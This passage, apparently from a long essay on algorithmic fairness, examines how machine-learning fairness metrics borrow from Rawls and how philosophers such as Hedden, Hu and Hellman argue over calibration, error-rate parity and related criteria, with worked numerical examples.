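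A charge against the "typical" paper is hard to test. It is easier to compare ideas that researchers have borrowed from Rawls by name with what he wrote.

### Equal opportunity at the moment of choice

In 2016 Matthew Joseph, Michael Kearns and colleagues posted a paper online called "Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning". They modelled their definition of fairness on fair equality of opportunity. They studied a type of problem called a contextual bandit. For example, a lender sees several new applicants each day, chooses one, and later learns whether that person repaid, but never learns whether the others would have. At first the lender knows little about how an applicant's details relate to repayment, so it has to learn from its own choices.

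*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes meritocratic fairness, a rule that Joseph and colleagues developed for this setting. Under this rule, it is unjust to prefer one person to another who is better qualified. In a 2018 version, the rule has to hold in every round and for every pair of applicants with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer picks. The lender may therefore give one applicant a better chance than another only when it has good evidence that the first is more likely to repay.

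Suppose the lender's data show that Ann's chance of repaying is between 70 and 80 per cent and Ben's is between 75 and 90. Either could be the better applicant, so the lender must give them equal chances. If more data narrow the ranges to 72–76 for Ann and 80–86 for Ben, it may choose Ben. Requiring equal chances when the ranges overlap can stop a lender from repeatedly choosing people from a familiar group simply because it knows more about them.

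Arif Khan and colleagues stress that Rawls's principle concerns opportunities to develop one's talents from childhood onward. By the time software compares two applicants, it is too late to provide those opportunities. They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a society chooses its warriors by an open contest of strength, but only the children of warriors get enough food and training to win.

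Suppose 100 children of warriors and 900 other children, all equally talented and equally willing to use their talents, grow up and compete for ten places. The children of warriors win all ten. This outcome satisfies meritocratic fairness because every winner is stronger than every loser, but it violates Rawls's principle because, with equal prospects, about nine of the ten places would go to the other children.

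Rawls called the weaker idea "careers open to talents", and he introduced it mainly to explain why it was not enough. He also denied that his principles would lead to a meritocratic society. So the definition in "Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning" captured a view that Rawls had rejected.

Later versions of the paper took the title "Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits" and no longer mentioned Rawls. The version published in 2018 was titled "Meritocratic fairness for infinite and contextual bandits", according to the reference list of *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022). The change of title does not show why the authors made it, but the new name is more accurate, and the mathematics did not depend on the old one. In 2020, a philosophical critique of the field still listed work by Joseph and colleagues among the attempts to formalize Rawls.

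The law firm's lottery that Arif Khan and colleagues suggest is closer to the purpose of Rawls's principle, but it is not quite his view either. Rawls expected a society to secure fair opportunity mainly through schools open to all and taxes that limit the accumulation of wealth, and a firm that hires by lottery does only a small part of this.

### The veil of ignorance and expected utility

In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues ask the designer of a model to imagine being one of the people it will be used to judge, without knowing which one. By their measure, the fairest model is the one the designer would prefer from this position. They describe the measure as "justified by the Rawlsian conception of fairness".

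To calculate it, they convert each person's benefit b into a utility, b raised to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1, and then average the utilities. If α is ½, utility is the square root of the benefit, so an increase from 0 to 1 is worth as much as an increase from 1 to 4. A person with this utility function dislikes risk and will accept a lower average benefit to avoid a bad result. A smaller α means a stronger dislike of risk.

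A society's average utility is the expected utility of someone with an equal chance of being anyone in it. The economist John Harsanyi used this idea to defend a form of utilitarianism in the 1950s, before Rawls published *A Theory of Justice*. Heidari and colleagues cite Harsanyi for their family of measures and say that the person behind the veil reasons "according to the utilitarian doctrine". Rawls, however, offered his theory as an alternative to utilitarianism. The parties in his theory have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, so they choose the society whose worst position is better than the worst position in any other. Harsanyi attacked this reasoning in 1975.

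The two methods can lead to different policy choices. Suppose two groups of equal size receive benefits of 10 and 4 under one policy and 7 and 5 under another.

| Rule | Benefits of 10 and 4 | Benefits of 7 and 5 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 14 | 12 | 10 and 4 |
| Highest sum of square roots | 5.16 | 4.88 | 10 and 4 |
| Highest minimum (maximin) | 4 | 5 | 7 and 5 |

The first policy scores higher for every α between 0 and 1, the range that Heidari and colleagues study. They point out that their formula approaches maximin as α falls towards minus infinity. The second policy already scores higher at α = −1, where the formula adds up −1/b and gives −0.343 for the second policy and −0.35 for the first. But they treat negative values of α as a limiting case and don't build their measure on them.

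The paper's opening example conflicts with maximin. One model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Heidari and colleagues think the second model is obviously better, since four people gain a good deal and one loses almost nothing. Most people would probably agree, but under maximin the first is better. Rawls considered a similar case, in which the rich would gain a billion dollars if the poor lost a penny, and replied that the difference principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities.

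It does not follow that a designer should use maximin. Rawls wrote that maximin is not generally a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty. He thought it suited the original position because the parties lack reliable probabilities, have little to gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could face intolerable results if they chose differently. Their choice is also permanent. The designer of a loan model usually has estimates of how often it will make each kind of mistake, and the bank can replace the model next year. For many models, Rawls's own reasoning therefore allows a rule like Harsanyi's. The measure may well be reasonable, but its support comes from Harsanyi's argument rather than Rawls's.

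The measure also differs from Rawls's theory in what the person behind the veil compares. In a test on the COMPAS data, Heidari and colleagues gave a benefit of 1 to everyone the model classified correctly, 0 to people who wrongly received the bad decision and 1.5 to people who wrongly received the good one. A reoffender the court rightly detains therefore scores the same as an innocent person it rightly releases. Someone who might turn out to be either would surely care which. These scores measure the gap between what people get and what they deserve. Rawls's parties compare whole lives, and he denied that a just society distributes shares according to moral desert.

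Another difference is who stands behind the veil. Rawls includes every member of society, even people who might be robbed, whereas Heidari and colleagues include only the people whom the model judges. Releasing everybody therefore scores best, and in group A it would raise the average benefit from 0.95 to 1.25. They avoid this result by looking for the most accurate model that reaches a chosen level of welfare, so their method accounts for victims of crime only through its concern for accuracy.

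### Minimizing the worst group's errors

The difference principle has inspired a simpler formula. In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) derive a "Rawls classifier", which minimizes the highest error rate of any group. They use accuracy as an example of the benefit that groups receive.

Like Rawls's principle, this formula depends on how the worst-off group does, not on the gap between groups. It therefore gives a designer no reason to level down. Shah and colleagues present it as an answer to the problem that equality constraints can harm even the group they are supposed to help.

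*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard 2020) divides a principle of distributive justice into a rule, which determines how to distribute something, and a measure, which determines what to distribute. Rawls's rule is to do as well as possible for the least advantaged. His measure is an index of primary goods, which are things people need whatever their plans in life, such as rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. The Rawls classifier keeps the rule but replaces the measure with accuracy.

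Accuracy is not a primary good, and more of it can leave people worse off. Suppose a better model flags the 100 reoffenders in A whom the tool misses and changes nothing else. The error rate in A falls from 20 to 10 per cent, but 100 more people from A are now in jail, and the 100 innocent people whom the tool had flagged are still there. Other residents of A may be safer, which could justify the change, but the error rate does not measure their safety either.

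The group with the worst predictions may be well off. Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 5 per cent of unskilled workers, because it correctly refuses nearly all of them, and about 15 per cent of wealthy self-employed applicants, whose incomes vary from year to year. The Rawls classifier would prioritise reducing errors about the wealthy applicants. But Rawls suggested that the least advantaged might be everyone with the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median.

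Lundgard discusses a 2018 paper by Hashimoto and colleagues, who applied the difference principle to software that suggests the next word in a text message. This software is usually less accurate for speakers of African-American English, because it was trained on fewer examples of their writing. Hashimoto and colleagues treated accuracy as the resource and tried to raise it for the group that had least. Lundgard thinks that speakers of the dialect might welcome better suggestions, or might find it insulting for a phone to imitate a way of speaking that they use partly to set themselves apart. The evaluation could not settle this, because it relied on anonymous online workers who rated the software as if they spoke one dialect or the other, and nobody recorded which they really spoke. Lundgard's worry is speculative, but Hashimoto and colleagues could have addressed it simply by asking some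 speakers.

Lundgard also objects that the paper skipped Rawls's order of priority, in which the difference principle comes last. Arif Khan and colleagues give an example that shows why the order matters. Hiring software that reads social media might use the support groups applicants join to infer that they have a disability. Applicants would then have a reason to leave those groups, which restricts their freedom of association even if the software satisfies a fairness metric. A designer who cares only about errors for the worst-served group might want such data, since they could improve predictions about disabled applicants.

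Reading Rawls more carefully would not meet all of Lundgard's concerns. Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that people with equal resources can differ in what they are able to do with them, especially if some are disabled, and he wanted to measure capabilities instead. Lundgard describes a job platform that sends blind applicants a fair share of its online tests, although the tests do not work with screen readers. Counting the tests sent would not reveal this problem. Sen's objection to Rawls's long list of primary goods is controversial, but it is much harder to answer when the only measure is one model's accuracy.

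Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, stays closer to Rawls by asking how a model affects people's welfare. One example is a simulation of American mortgage lending by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. Making the model fairer reduced the gap in approval rates between black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.46 percentage points. Approvals of black applicants rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from about $258,000 to $164,000. A false positive here is a loan that the borrower cannot repay, and the overall false positive rate more than quadrupled.

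On Buijsman's reading of the difference principle, the smaller loans matter little in themselves, and total lending to black applicants still rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion. The test is whether the new loans that people can repay do more good than the new defaults do harm. The simulation results did not include the number of defaults among black applicants, so Buijsman can only say that a net loss seems plausible. The Rawls classifier would not make this comparison, because it counts a wrongly refused loan and a ruinous one as one error each.

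Buijsman makes a similar objection to a 2022 definition called "MinMax fairness", which is also presented as Rawlsian. It counts a model as fair if the model "does not make more systematic errors" for any subgroup than for the others. Buijsman objects that this ignores how well off people are in absolute terms and does not identify the worst-off people in society. The wording is also a problem because ensuring that no group has more errors than another is a different goal from minimizing the largest error rate, and a designer could achieve it by levelling down. Supporters say that the approach avoids levelling down and works without data on race or sex, because it focuses the model on whichever cases it gets most wrong. Those are good reasons to try it, but they are based on the problems of other metrics, not on the original position.

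### Who the least advantaged are

Most researchers who apply the difference principle compare races or sexes. Jørgensen and Søgaard (2022), in *Rawlsian AI Fairness Loopholes*, criticise the field's use of Rawls but still assume that his principle applies to such groups. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, objects that the principle "is concerned with income groups, not groups defined by protected attributes". If this is right, much supposedly Rawlsian work compares the wrong groups.

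Section 16 of *A Theory of Justice* supports Silva only in part. Rawls wanted to judge a society from as few points of view as possible. He chose the position of an equal citizen, which everyone shares, and the various levels of income and wealth. But he added that if a society bases unequal basic rights on fixed natural characteristics, those characteristics define relevant positions too. He named sex, race and culture as examples. If men have more rights than women, the inequality is justified only if it benefits women and they could accept it. Rawls thought such inequalities hardly ever pass this test, so a just society would ordinarily need only the first two kinds of position.

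Silva's claim therefore holds for a just society, but Silva should have stated that limit, because the societies that use risk scores are not fully just. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls extended the exception to cases in which such characteristics leave some people with lesser opportunities. Many complaints about race in America fit that description better than they fit one of unequal legal rights.

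The exception does not justify the Rawls classifier, because it concerns rights and opportunities in a society's main institutions, and a higher error rate does not always reduce either. A judge who detains more innocent black defendants than white ones is restricting their liberty, but it is far less clear that a phone's poor suggestions deprive anyone of a basic right. A researcher who wants to use race in a Rawlsian argument has to explain which right or opportunity the model affects, and few of the formulas have a place for that explanation.

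*Justice as Fairness* also warns against choosing the least advantaged group in advance. Rawls held that the least advantaged are whoever is worst off under a given arrangement, so they can be different people under different arrangements. The Rawls classifier follows him here. If one model misclassifies 20 per cent of A and 8 per cent of B, and another misclassifies 12 per cent of A and 14 per cent of B, the classifier compares 20 with 14, the highest error rate under each model, even though the rates are for different groups. Buijsman, by contrast, considers only black applicants in the mortgage example, and admits that they do not precisely coincide with the worst off.

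Buijsman considers whether the worst off in a hospital are the sickest patients or the poorest, and prefers the poorest because Rawls was writing about society as a whole. The sickest would still often get priority in treatment, but the system's fairness would depend on the welfare of the poor. This is a defensible interpretation of who counts as least advantaged, but it is odd guidance for a tool that detects lung cancer, which suggests that Rawls's principle may not be suited to this use.

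Jørgensen and Søgaard say that AI researchers and developers have "uniformly adopted a Rawlsian definition of fairness", on which a technology is fair if it works as well as possible for the least advantaged. They warn that companies can exploit this definition. A company might design a product for people who already own the latest devices and promise that everyone else will benefit later, or it might test the product on a representative sample of its current users, which leaves out people who can't yet use it. The warning is sensible, but "uniformly" is wrong. Most of the standard metrics require some kind of equality between groups, and Kuppler and colleagues found that none of the ten they examined gave priority to the worse off. Testing only on current users also departs from Rawls, who would not have let a company decide that only its customers count.

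### One classifier and the basic structure

Every borrowing so far takes a principle that Rawls designed for the basic structure of society and applies it to a single model. Silva thinks going straight from principles for a constitution to limits on an algorithm's output is "too big a jump". Michelson makes a similar point about predicting reoffending. Rawls's first principle protects liberties such as freedom of speech, while the complaint about a risk tool may be that it sends more members of one community to jail. Michelson leaves open whether principles like Rawls's first can ever justify a metric for problems like this.

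In a 1974 article, Rawls wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and said it was not meant to govern how a doctor treats patients or how a university treats its students. Papers on fair machine learning often use medical diagnosis and university admissions as examples.

*A Theory of Justice* also describes four stages through which the principles should reach individual decisions. The parties in the original position choose the principles, delegates write a constitution, legislators pass laws, and judges and officials apply those laws to particular cases. People learn more at each stage, until the judges and officials know all the facts. The principle of equal liberty mainly guides the constitution, and the difference principle mainly guides legislation. A score for one defendant belongs to the last stage, where an official should apply a just law rather than work out the difference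 principle afresh.

This arrangement makes practical sense because the difference principle compares whole systems of institutions, and the effect of one part depends on the others. Suppose a bank can choose between two lending rules. One makes each of the poorest households $100 a year better off. The other does nothing for them directly but earns higher profits, and taxes on those profits pay for benefits worth $150 to each of the same households. A designer who looks only at the bank's model will prefer the first rule, while the difference principle favours the second. Without the tax, the principle would favour the first, but the bank's data would not show whether the tax existed.

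The best-known reply comes from Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. Silva reports that Gabriel argues strongly for including AI in the basic structure, rather than taking for granted that it belongs there. He reasons that courts, welfare offices and other major institutions increasingly work through AI systems, so principles of justice for those institutions also apply to the systems. This argument is persuasive for COMPAS, which affects who loses their liberty, but much less so for software that completes text messages.

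Even where Gabriel is right, getting from the basic structure to a metric takes a further argument. If a risk tool is part of the court system, Rawls's principles apply to the whole system, including the tool. They might require the state to pay for better defence lawyers before anyone adjusts an error rate. Gabriel's conclusions fit this better than a formula would. One is that AI systems in these roles must meet a standard of public justification, which could bar a company from hiding how a sentencing tool works from the people the tool affects.

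Buijsman defends the smaller scale differently, arguing that companies are part of society and that a society can't realise Rawls's principles if only its government cares about them. A bank should therefore consider the worst off when it chooses a lending model, although it need not also improve the schools. This resembles the philosopher G. A. Cohen's objection to Rawls that people who truly accept the difference principle would let it guide their own economic choices, instead of demanding high pay for using their talents. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin had likewise complained that Rawls gave too little attention to injustice within the family.

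Buijsman's position has respectable defenders, but they are critics of Rawls. Rawls expected citizens to support just institutions and, within them, mostly left people free to pursue their own ends. Someone who thinks that a bank must maximise the welfare of the worst off has amended Rawls's theory and needs Cohen's argument, or a similar one, to justify the change. Buijsman acknowledges that Rawls had a broader scope in mind and gives a reason for departing from it, which is more than many of the technical papers do.

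Silva goes further and concludes that Rawls is the wrong philosopher for thinking about racist or sexist software. On Silva's reading, Rawls's nonideal theory asks only which steps lead towards a just society, so it may permit leaving a particular injustice alone for now. Silva's example is an exercise that Jane Elliott, an Iowa schoolteacher, ran after Martin Luther King was assassinated. To help her pupils understand racism, she told them that blue-eyed people were better and barred the brown-eyed children from the playground equipment. If the class were a society, Silva says, Rawls would call it unjust because it failed to realise his two principles rather than because of the prejudice itself.

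That is a fair criticism of how little Rawls wrote about prejudice and social power, but it makes him sound more indifferent than he was. He treated the wrongness of racial discrimination as a fixed point that any theory of justice has to fit. But he does not provide a method for deciding what Amazon should do about a biased program for sorting CVs. Silva's preference for Young, whose theory starts from how social structures disadvantage groups, is easier to defend on that ground.

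### Inspiration and authority

A computer scientist might reply that a technical paper is not a commentary on Rawls. Scientists often adapt ideas from other fields, and an inaccurate name is no reason to reject a good algorithm. Rawls himself borrowed from economists when he described choice under uncertainty. Philosophers also disagree about what he meant, so allowing only those who read him correctly to cite him would exclude some philosophers too.

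This is a good defence of the mathematics, and a fair one of a paper that only mentions Rawls as the source of an idea, as Dwork and colleagues did when they suggested that a measure of similarity should be public and open to revision. It fails when a paper uses Rawls's name in place of an argument. If a measure is "justified by" Rawls's conception of fairness, readers who trust Rawls have a reason to trust the measure, but they lose that reason if the measure follows Harsanyi instead.

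We can test each proposal by removing Rawls's name and seeing what still supports it. Meritocratic fairness can be defended without him, as the paper's change of title suggests, but only to someone who accepts that current qualifications are what matter. The welfare measure can rest on Harsanyi's argument, but it also needs a defence of the numbers it uses for benefit. The case for minimizing the worst group's errors rests on the harm that levelling down does, a reason that is strong when errors hurt the people they concern but weak otherwise. Each proposal therefore depends on a disputable premise that Rawls either rejected or never discussed.

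Critics who show that a metric is not Rawlsian have not shown that it is unfair. Lundgard does argue that the field's measures can entrench injustice, but bases this argument on what people can do with the resources they receive, not on the measures' departures from Rawls. A court deciding whether to use the Rawls classifier would learn little from hearing that Rawls would have rejected it, and more from hearing that it counts mistakenly releasing a reoffender and mistakenly detaining an innocent person as the same loss.

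## Whether philosophical argument has settled which metric is fair

Philosophers can also argue about metrics without relying on Rawls or any other theory of justice. They describe a case in which a predictor is obviously fair and check whether it satisfies a given metric. If it doesn't, satisfying that metric isn't necessary for fairness. If this method ruled out every metric but one, it would settle the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe without a vote or a statute.

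The philosopher Brian Hedden has made the best-developed attempt. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he lists eleven criteria that researchers have proposed and argues that fairness requires none of them except, perhaps, calibration within groups. This conclusion counts against ProPublica, but it doesn't vindicate Northpointe either, because predictive parity is among the ten criteria Hedden rejects.

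### Coins and rooms

In Hedden's thought experiment, everyone in a population receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. Hedden's predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room assignment.

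Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 people with 0.75 coins and 1 of the 8 with 0.125 coins get heads. In room B, 6 of the 10 people with 0.6 coins and 4 of the 10 with 0.4 coins do. Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

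| Quantity that should be equal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct (predictive parity) | 9/12 | 6/10 |
| Share of tails predictions that are correct | 7/8 | 6/10 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
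| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 | 8/20 |
| Share of people predicted to get heads (statistical parity) | 12/20 | 10/20 |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 12/10 | 10/10 |

The predictor fails all ten of these criteria. But it satisfies calibration within groups, because the share of people who get heads matches the score at every score. For example, 75 per cent of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads.

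These failures arise because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Hedden connects this to infra-marginality, the problem that error rates depend on how many clear cases a group contains as well as on how the predictor treats the borderline ones. The impossibility theorems don't explain the failures, since the base rates are equal. A predictor could satisfy all eleven criteria on average by ignoring the labels, giving everyone a score of 0.5 and guessing at random. But it would be right about only 20 of the 40 people, while the predictor that reads the labels is right about 28.

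### From the coins to the conclusion

Hedden's argument has three premises:

1. The predictor that reads the labels is perfectly fair.
2. It violates ten of the eleven criteria.
3. If fairness requires a criterion, every fair predictor satisfies it.

It follows that fairness requires none of the ten. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and the third premise only states what it means for fairness to require something. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the predictor is fair, by which Hedden means that it treats no one unfairly because of the room they are in. The room does not affect a person's score or which coin they have, and no other predictor could be expected to do better.

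One might object that fairness isn't at issue when nothing depends on the predictions. Hedden replies that this concedes that the predictor is fair, and that adding prizes would not make it treat anyone differently because of their room. The argument also works without coins, for example with a predictor of reoffending whose scores match each defendant's true probability, if the defendants are sent to two rooms at random. Past injustice may have shaped the facts the predictor uses, and its error rates may differ between the rooms, but it still doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

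The argument for calibration is much weaker. The example does not really test calibration, because the predictor's scores are stipulated to be the true chances and so could not have violated it. Hedden acknowledges this and adds a short argument that if the same score went with different probabilities in two groups, relying on it would seem to mean treating people differently because of their group.

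Calibration can also conflict with the common idea that a fair predictor should not use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but each coin in room A has a 10 per cent chance of heads and each coin in room B has a 30 per cent chance. A predictor can then give calibrated scores only by using the room. If the groups were races, it would have to use race. Hedden would sooner give up the rule against using group membership than calibration, but many people would choose the other way.

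### What a calibrated score means

Hedden's argument for calibration relies on the popular idea that a calibrated score means the same thing whoever receives it. Hu (2024) denies this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Real people belong to many groups at once, and a tool can be calibrated for some of those groups and not for others.

In Hu's example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80 per cent chance of the outcome. The table shows how often the outcome occurs in each of eight groups of equal size.

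| | Men aged 35 | Women aged 35 | Men aged 20 | Women aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| White | 100% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

The average is 80 per cent for black people, white people and people of each age, so the score is calibrated by race and age. But the average is 92.5 per cent for men and 67.5 per cent for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her chance is 80 per cent if we classify her by race or age, 67.5 per cent by sex, and 70 per cent by all three.

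Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they have not agreed on a solution. Calibration by race would let us interpret Emily's score only if race were the right way to classify her, and people who praise calibration don't argue that it is. A designer can't solve the problem by calibrating the tool for every group, because whenever a tool makes mistakes, the people it was wrong about form a group for which it is not calibrated. Hu adds that if we knew the right group for each person, we could look up that group's probability and would no longer need calibration to interpret the score.

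As a defender could point out, calibration only requires that white people with a score of 8 have the same average risk as black people with a score of 8. But that doesn't help Emily, whose score overstates her risk if the figure for white women of her age is the right one.

Hu's argument undermines the claim that calibration protects individuals. It also explains why calibration seemed so appealing in Hedden's rooms example, where each label gives a coin's true chance and no further fact about its owner could change the prediction, a condition that no court's scores meet. However, the argument gives no reason to accept the ten criteria that Hedden rejected. Hu also allows that calibration may have some other justification, for example as a diagnostic.

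In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen reaches a similar conclusion by comparing algorithms with ordinary decisions such as hiring, where we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Suppose that interviews predict job performance slightly better for local applicants than for foreign ones. Before calling this unfair to foreign applicants, we would want to know whether the interviews make them look worse than they are, because they have less to complain about if the errors mostly make them look better.

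### Unequal errors as evidence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) also thinks that the direction of the mistakes matters more than whether a test is equally accurate for everyone. Hellman argues that predictive parity is about what to believe, while fairness is usually about what to do. In one example where the two differ, a paediatrician thinks it very unlikely that a bat has given a baby rabies but recommends treatment anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal.

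How to act depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries required proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants but convicted black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, they would obviously be discriminating. Hellman points out that one could also describe this double standard as different ratios of wrongful convictions to wrongful acquittals for the two groups.

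She therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. ProPublica's figures give a ratio of about 1.6 for black defendants (45 to 28 per cent) and 0.5 for white defendants (23 to 48 per cent). COMPAS appears to give less weight to wrongly detaining a black defendant than to wrongly detaining a white one.

Hellman concludes, however, that unequal ratios of error rates suggest unfairness but are not unfair in themselves. A cut-off reflects how a court weighs the two kinds of mistake for people against whom it has the same evidence, while the error rates cover everyone, including people against whom the evidence is much stronger or weaker. In the coin example, the cut-off is 0.5 in both rooms, but the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B.

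Levelling down would remove some of the unfairness if the gap in errors were itself the unfairness. If the gap is only evidence of unfairness, the right response is to investigate, because levelling down would hide a possible problem without solving it.

Hellman suggests looking for two problems with the data. The data may be inaccurate, for instance because police are more likely to arrest black people who reoffend than white people who do. Or the data may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that refuses to release them for this reason makes them worse off because someone else mistreated them. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice". She thinks a large gap in errors gives officials an extra reason to pay for better data and to hesitate before using what they have.

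She also recommends making tools more accurate, even if that requires using race. For example, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among black ones. A tool that used race could then leave housing out of black defendants' risk scores, instead of penalising them for something unrelated to their risk.

Hedden agrees that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, but notes that the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know about the groups. In the coin example, the difference is not evidence of unfairness because we already know that chance produced it. American courts have good reasons to distrust their arrest data, but those reasons would justify an investigation even if the error rates were equal, so the gap may add less evidence than it seems to. The error rates do show how many innocent people in each group the tool's mistakes harm.

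According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King (2025) start from the idea that a fair decision-maker cares equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which can be explained away. Their reasons differ from Hellman's, but an auditor who followed either would compute much the same measure and then look for an explanation of any difference.

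### Artificial groups and real ones

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone accept that the predictor in the rooms example is not unfair, but deny that we can learn much about real groups from this. In the example, an innocent statistical fact fully explains the difference between the rooms, nobody has suffered an injustice, and nothing is at stake. The case begins to look less fair as one adds past injustice, real stakes, and a less innocent explanation for the difference.

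Suppose that people receive $10 each time the predictor gets their coin right. On average, people in room A earn $8 a round and people in room B earn $6. After a hundred rounds with the same coins and rooms, the averages are $800 and $600. Few people would call this arrangement fair if people in room B had hard-to-predict coins because officials took the better ones from their parents.

Hedden can reply that the arrangement is unfair but the predictor isn't, so someone should change the payments. He compares this to a city that charges drivers to reduce traffic. The charge takes a larger share of a poor driver's income, but the city can cut income tax for low earners instead of abolishing the charge. This is a good answer when the same government controls both policies. A company that sells risk scores can't change the tax system or the bail laws. Hedden grants that there is sometimes good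 reason to modify a fair tool when nobody will fix the problem elsewhere.

Lazar and Stone propose that a model is unjust if it could perform better for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. The coin predictor passes this test even after we add the theft, because nobody can predict the coins in room B any better. Exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin, partly because cameras use lighter skin as the default, probably fails it. The coin example therefore assumes an answer to the question they care about most, whether someone could have built a better model. But their principle doesn't settle the COMPAS dispute, because ProPublica and Northpointe could each measure performance with their own metric.

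Another problem with artificial groups is that their members have no history. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe a single mother who has gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A mortgage lender's software gives her the same credit risk as an applicant who has faced no such disadvantage. If the software is accurate, both are equally likely to default, and a calibrated score treats them alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the injustice behind her risk makes the two cases relevantly different. But this does not show that the lender should approve her mortgage, because she would lose her home if she defaulted.

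*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a direct reply to Hedden, which is that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

None of these replies refutes Hedden's narrow conclusion. A single fair predictor with unequal error rates is enough to show that fairness does not require equal error rates in every case. But a judge wants to know whether fairness requires them for black and white defendants in Florida, and it might, even though it doesn't in Hedden's coin example.

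### Three other proposals

Benjamin Eva denies that fairness requires calibration and proposes replacing it with base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between groups' average risk scores to match the difference between their base rates. If 20 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another will default on their loans, the second group's average score should be ten points higher.

Eva argues against calibration with the example of a tool that scores drivers by their credit records alone. The table shows the results for 80 drivers in four equal groups.

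| | Drivers who have accidents | Accidents the score implies |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3 | 4 |
| Young, bad credit | 3 | 8 |
| Old, good credit | 2 | 4 |
| Old, bad credit | 4 | 8 |

The tool is not calibrated by age. Among drivers with good credit, the old are safer than the young but get the same score, while among drivers with bad credit, the young are safer but again get the same score. Young and old drivers have the same accident rate overall and the same average score, so the two errors cancel out. Eva concludes that the tool is fair to both ages.

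Hu doubts that many people would share this judgment. Credit is unrelated to accidents among young drivers, yet a young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of one with good credit. An old driver with good credit who is scored harshly may not care that the tool compensates by scoring other old drivers leniently.

Hedden's coin example doesn't refute Eva's condition, base-rate tracking, because the average score in each room is 0.5, the same as the base rate. But base-rate tracking is a very weak condition. If the predictor swapped the scores in room B, giving 0.4 to everyone with a 0.6 coin and 0.6 to everyone with a 0.4 coin, the average would still be 0.5. It is also unclear whether fairness always requires even this much. The encyclopedia gives airport screening, which Binns also discussed, as a possible exception.

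David Gray Grant defends a version of equalized odds as a requirement of fairness. Grant worries that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay a loan have trouble proving it. Suppose that 100 poor applicants and 100 rich ones would all repay, and the bank approves only people with savings. If 30 of the poor applicants and 80 of the rich ones have savings, the bank refuses 70 poor applicants and only 20 rich ones, even though its scores could be perfectly calibrated.

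Before the toss, nothing distinguishes a 0.6 coin that will land tails from one that will land heads, but a reliable tenant may have years of rent receipts that the bank never asked for. The complaint about unequal errors is much stronger when people have evidence that an institution ignores. Equalized odds doesn't require the bank to look at the receipts, though, and the bank could also equalize the error rate at issue here by refusing 50 more reliable rich applicants.

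Fabian Beigang tries to reconcile predictive parity with equalized odds by applying both metrics only to matched people. An auditor would match members of the two groups who are alike in every respect except the trait at issue, such as race.

Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a past arrest reoffend and 10 per cent of everyone else does. Group A contains 800 people with a past arrest and 200 without, and group B contains 200 with and 800 without. The base rates are then 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B, as in the example of the risk tool. A simple tool flags everyone with a past arrest.

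| | All of A | All of B | 400 matched people from A | 400 matched people from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 480 of 500 | 120 of 200 | 120 of 140 | 120 of 140 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 320 of 500 | 80 of 800 | 80 of 260 | 80 of 260 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

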